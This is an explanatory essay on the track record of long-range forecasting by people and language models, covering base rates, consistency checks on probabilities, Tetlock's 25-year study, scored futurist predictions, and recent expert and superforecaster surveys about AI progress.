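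Models forecast worst when they confidently remembered the wrong outcomes of similar events. For each of the ten questions about similar events that a model got wrong instead of partly right, the squared error of its forecast was about 0.02 higher. Remembering nothing was associated with only about a third of that increase. For forecasting questions that were still open, the researchers could measure only how far forecasts were from the market price, and models with better memories were closer to it. The study doesn't show that false memories cause bad forecasts, because thin coverage of a topic in the training data could cause both.

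If false memories do cause the errors, a lack of information about 2050 may harm forecasts less than a misleading comparison with the past. A model might correctly recall that past machines created new jobs, but mistakenly treat machines that can do any job as another example. This study didn't test for mistakes about which cases are similar.

### Why short contests reward base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Over a few months, most governments, laws and companies stay as they are, so a forecaster who starts from the base rate and adjusts it slightly will usually do well. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Metaculus reports that in one comparison, bots gave a 20% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, while professionals gave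 78% because he had attended the previous two. He did not attend, and Metaculus credits the bots' better forecast to the greater weight they gave the status quo. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that expecting slow change, a good habit for short-term questions, may be a bad one for long-term questions.

A short contest can hardly reveal that a forecaster is wrong about the long run. Suppose AI has a 0.5% chance of starting to transform society in any given quarter. The chance that this happens during the 96 quarters from 2027 to the end of 2050 is then 38%. A forecaster who thinks the quarterly chance is 0.05% would estimate only 5%. On a question about the next quarter, this mistake adds only (0.005 − 0.0005)² = 0.00002 to the forecaster's average Brier score. The gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in January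 2026 was more than 800 times larger, and measuring it took many questions.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a long-range forecast that shows the same habit. Alexander obtained it from the company FutureSearch, whose system gave a 7% chance that the US rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system listed sensible obstacles, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, and concluded that the goal was extraordinarily hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". The published explanation doesn't address how likely such acceleration is or how it would change the estimate.

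Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing the system instead to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't work, because the system raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out the consequences. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Conditional questions ask what would happen if something else happened first, such as "What will work be like if alignment succeeds?" The staff expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

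### Checking forecasts for consistency

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1, and P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B given A). If a set of forecasts breaks these rules, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

Current systems often break the rules of probability when they answer each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have summed to 1, but the sum had an average squared error of 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 0.22. For example, it might give a 70% chance that a candidate wins and a 52% chance that the same candidate does not.

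For a case about 2050, let A be "AI systems can do nearly all paid work by 2050" and B be "people are still in control of AI in 2050". Suppose a model gives these answers in separate conversations:

- P(A) = 0.60
- P(not A) = 0.55
- P(B given A) = 0.50
- P(A and B) = 0.45

The first two answers add up to 1.15. Someone who treated them as fair prices could pay $1.15 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, and so lose 15 cents whatever happens. The last answer is also inconsistent with the others, because 0.60 × 0.50 is 0.30.

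The model could repair these answers in many ways. If P(not A) becomes 0.40, it could lower P(A and B) to 0.30 or raise P(B given A) to 0.75. Both sets of answers are consistent, but they differ on how likely people are to keep control. The rules don't determine which is closer to the truth.

Consistency checks can also show that a forecast has left out an unusual future. If FutureSearch's system gave transformative AI a 30% chance by 2040, and a 50% chance of halving infections in that case, the overall chance of halving infections would have to be at least 15%, so its answer of 7% would be inconsistent. But if it gave transformative AI only a 2% chance, 7% could be consistent, even if 2% was far too low.

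Chandak and colleagues' training made forecasts on questions up to 2028 more consistent, by 44% on a measure based on sure-loss bets and by 19% on a statistical measure. Yuan and colleagues raised both accuracy and consistency by training a model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90%. When they had a model without this training reconcile the forecasts, it removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

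A model can likewise give perfectly consistent forecasts of 2050 that are all wrong in the same direction. If it assumes that most adults will still have jobs, it can derive figures for commuting, pensions and income tax that agree with one another even if the assumption is false.

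## How well people have forecast distant and unfamiliar futures

People wrote nearly all the forecasts of distant futures that a language model learns from. A model that copies those forecasts will be about as accurate as they were. It might do better by combining more sources than any one forecaster had read, or by noticing which methods failed in the past, so the human record doesn't limit what a model could work out.

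### Geopolitical forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range probabilities in 1988 and 1997, and could score the last of the 25-year forecasts in 2022. The results appear in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 countries or other groups was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters. Averaged over the three periods, their Brier scores (lower is better) were:

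| Questions | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the true overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column is the score a forecaster would get by knowing in advance how often change would happen and giving that frequency as every answer. Both groups beat that score, so they could tell riskier cases from safer ones. Specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting them, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Errors also grew 2.5 times as fast with distance on the border questions.

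These results count against the view that nobody can forecast decades ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage rests on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. Someone forecasting the world after successful alignment would face harder questions about a less placid period.

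The 1997 forecasters also estimated the probability of nuclear war in the next ten years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% and the others gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. The researchers calculated that if a war had broken out before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73 (lower is better). A good record from a calm period is therefore weak evidence about who would foresee a sharp break.

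Forecasters also tended to underestimate how much risk builds up over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five years, and the risk stays constant, it has a 19% chance over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years gave it too low a chance over the longer periods. A language model could easily do this calculation, so it doesn't have to repeat the mistake.

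### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Tetlock's forecasts are unusual because he asked for probabilities of stated events. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for other collections of forecasts at least ten years ahead. He found little he could learn from, and judged many of the forecasts too vague to score. Anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. But whether a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 came true depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

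Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so we can't tell from their hits and misses alone whether they were well calibrated. Suppose half of someone's predictions come true. If the forecaster gave each a 50% chance, the forecasts were well calibrated and the Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster gave each a 90% chance, the score is 0.41, which is much worse.

It is also usually impossible to tell how hard the predictions were, because nobody recorded what an ordinary educated person or a simple trend line would have predicted at the time. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent studies never checked the predictions afterward, so the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy.

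Much writing about life after advanced AI makes predictions too vague to check. For example, a prediction that people in 2050 will be free to pursue what matters to them could fit almost any outcome. A model trained on such writing learns to make similarly vague forecasts, and it gets few examples of forecasts paired with their results.

### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky thought even imperfect scoring would be informative, so he commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for being right. Arb searched only their nonfiction, covering 475 files, or about a third of it. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column below shows those results recalculated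 with every unclear case counted as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the unclear cases | Share right if unclear cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's predictions impressed Karnofsky. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would study documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though he wrongly expected ground traffic to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad, since many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. On predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

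Dan Luu was much harsher in *futurist predictions*, which scored the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, who predicts ever faster technological progress, was right 7% of the time, although one of his business partners had publicised a figure of 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others could not be scored because their predictions were too vague or mostly about dates still to come.

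Luu also criticised Karnofsky's marking, arguing that near misses should count as misses and that some of the predictions Arb marked as right were not predictions at all. One was a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Karnofsky had also cited a study in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. About 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

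Strict marking can also produce errors. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the first person reached space in 1961. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb had marked this prediction as incorrect.

Marking style can change a score a lot. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading, and between 7 and 8 for getting the general direction right. But most of the gap between the two assessments comes from the choice of people and predictions, not from marking style. Counting every unclear case as wrong lowers Asimov's score only to 35%, and Luu accepts that the three writers did significantly better than the futurists. Kurzweil's predictions included some very bold ones, such as that by about 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. At the other extreme, the economist Bryan Caplan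 reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly against people who expected something dramatic. Someone who forecasts like Caplan will not predict a great change until it is nearly certain, so a perfect record of this kind would be no help in forecasting the world after alignment.

Karnofsky and Luu also used the scores to answer different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a 40% to 50% hit rate on interesting predictions is enough to show that they can. Luu asked whether anyone should rely on the forecasts as written, and for most of the futurists the answer is plainly no. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper in which about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* were judged accurate. Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90% to 95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident.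 Both readings can be right, and a model could learn from such a book while trusting its forecasts less than Kahn and Wiener did.

### Technology and its effects on society

Arb's data also separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals gives these shares of correct predictions, leaving out unclear cases:

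| Writer | What technology could do | Effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three writers did worse on social effects. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the social predictions may have been harder to score fairly. But *Futurism's Track Record* reports the same impression from a wider reading of old predictions: futurists were often right about what would become feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting long-term consequences for society.

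In one of Luu's examples, Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap telephone lines would become, and inferred that homes would have many of them. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't see that they would remove the need for extra lines. Luu also describes the futurist Jacque Fresco, who in 1969 tried to derive the future from people's values, an approach much like the argument from values. Fresco assumed that people would come to share his values, and Luu found no accurate predictions among those whose dates had passed. This is one careless attempt, but it shows how easily forecasters can substitute their own preferences for evidence about what other people want.

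A forecast of an aligned world is largely about social effects. If a language model inherits the pattern in Arb's data, it will predict what machines can do in 2050 more reliably than how people will live with them.

### What forecasters expected of AI

The most systematic recent test of forecasts about AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that came about:

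| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. They overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts' forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Expecting more progress than forecasters do would therefore be a bad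 general rule for a model to learn.

Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the prediction of no change, but it did not beat the trend. A language model is trained on many people's views and could produce something like a group median. But that median would keep any error most people share, such as expecting too little of AI.

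Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. So even if a model could identify the best short-term forecasters in its training text, that would not show whose view of 2100 it should copy.

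One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Forecasts for 2025 don't fully fit Astral Codex Ten's claim that the best forecasters underestimate AI every year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters as a group were about right on benchmark scores that year, but expected too little growth in AI companies' revenue and too much public attention to AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the clear exception among the benchmarks was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The large errors have mostly been in longer-range forecasts and in forecasts of milestones such as a famous mathematical proof.

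### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, in which panellists forecast how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, both groups had shifted towards larger effects, and the superforecasters had shifted about twice as much as the experts.

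The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. Assuming the panelists do reach that agreement, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039.

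AI nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

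The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people. Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The remaining 98% includes worlds where AI never becomes capable enough for alignment to be tested and worlds where people lose control of AI without mass deaths, so it is not the chance of successful alignment.

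In the panel's eighth wave, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Only 50.9% of superforecasters agreed about relationships.

Expert forecasts of employment can differ considerably from official projections. In April 2026 the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) published preliminary forecasts from a Metaculus tournament, two weeks after it began. Forecasters expected American employment to fall 3.4% by 2035, while the government projected 3.1% growth over the decade. They also expected unemployment among new graduates to more than double, to 12%. These are large changes for labour economics, but most adults would still have jobs. A model that copied either forecast would describe a 2035 much like today.

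### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

Ezra Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts that assume rapid AI progress, which is closer to asking about life after alignment. According to Klement's summary of the study in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the participants included 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public. They forecast economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, where rapid progress would bring something close to artificial general intelligence.

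The forecasters expected slow AI progress to make almost no difference to economic growth, and moderate progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to the annual growth rate. They expected rapid progress to raise growth substantially, but only the AI industry specialists forecast more than 4% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in about 18 years.

Such moderate numbers may be justified, for example because firms are slow to adopt new systems. Forecasters may also have started from familiar growth rates and adjusted too little, as Tetlock's forecasters did when they moved from five-year to 25-year forecasts. The AI industry specialists know the technology best, but they also stand to gain from high expectations. The results can't show who is right, and if rapid progress doesn't arrive by 2030, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed it.

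Conditional forecasts can also mislead someone who wants to know what a change would cause. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. Such a forecast could be accurate because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, even if their victory does no harm. Similarly, alignment may be more likely to succeed in worlds where governments slow AI development. A forecast that daily life changes gradually after successful alignment might then reflect the effect of the slowdown.

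One remedy is to add the other causes to the question. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has tested how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the game Freeciv to study such forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

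### Language models on the future of AI

Published evidence doesn't yet show that language models forecast distant and unfamiliar futures better than people do. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as the best human forecasters have, so matching people on ordinary questions has not been enough to forecast it accurately.

The method that makes AI systems good at other forecasts is a likely cause of their underestimates. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the main advantage of these systems is speed. They can support almost every part of a forecast with historical frequencies and detailed analysis that would take a person a week. This helps greatly when history is a good guide, but when it isn't, the same system can produce an underestimate with extensive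 supporting analysis.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute started publishing weekly forecasts by several leading models of the chance of catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model does its own web research and gives a probability with its reasons. The forecasts also cover how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Changes from week to week may show which kinds of news affect the forecasts.

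If these model forecasts agreed with the expert panel's, that would be weak support for either, because the models can find the panel's published figures on the web. If they disagreed, nobody could tell for years which was better. Researchers could run a fairer test by having models answer the panel's near-term questions, such as the METR result, before any human forecasts were published, and then checking whether the models' errors were smaller than people's or the same.

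### Trends, reference classes and scenarios

Extending trends has worked well for forecasting AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030. The trend line projected that AI would match that score in November 2026, and by July the best systems were already statistically tied with the superforecasters. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters got Cybench wrong partly because they didn't extend the existing trend.

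Forecasters who extrapolate trends can misjudge the trend. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that the rise would speed up. Luu found that American life expectancy had been rising by about 0.2 years per year, and that growth since 1950 had been roughly steady or slowing. Pessimists have made the same kind of mistake, as Paul Ehrlich did in 1968 when he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Trends are also no help in forecasting something nobody has measured yet, such as how people spend their time when they don't need to work.

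Another method is to start from the base rate in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. This works well when there are many cases and the new one resembles them. In summer 2026, forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Whether or not they reasoned from a base rate, their forecast was close to the historical one, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the list appeared, or about 4% a year. But those mathematicians worked without AI, so the past cases differed from the one being forecast.

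Society has transformed so few times that any estimate of how likely another transformation is depends on which past events we count. If we count agriculture and industrialisation as two such changes in roughly 12,000 years, the chance of another between 2026 and 2040 is about 0.2%. The panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effects would be at least comparable to those of agriculture by 2040, so they clearly relied on something other than this base rate. We have no track record for testing either estimate.

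Luu found that people who knew their subject in depth made better predictions. In the 1990s, for example, Microsoft's leaders wrote that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system, and explained how. Luu chose such examples from memory, so their accuracy may partly reflect luck. A language model has read more about most subjects than any futurist, so it could avoid many of the errors that Luu attributes to shallow knowledge, but nobody can yet have deep knowledge of an aligned world.

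Writing a scenario step by step makes the author work out what each development would lead to. AI systems reportedly fail to do this when they are simply told to assume fast progress. The best-known success is "What 2026 Looks Like", which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Scott Alexander judged that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2025), though Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. Alexander was by then working with him on another scenario. People also remember "What 2026 Looks Like" because it did well, and nobody seems to have scored a full set of scenarios from 2021 for comparison.

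Scenario writers can correct their dates as evidence comes in. In 2026, three months after publishing its timelines, the AI Futures Project moved them earlier, and Kokotajlo brought his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029. They could update so soon because new results on coding appear every few weeks. Sempere points out that long-range forecasters get very few chances to check and correct their predictions, and someone describing daily life in 2050 would wait more than twenty years for the first.
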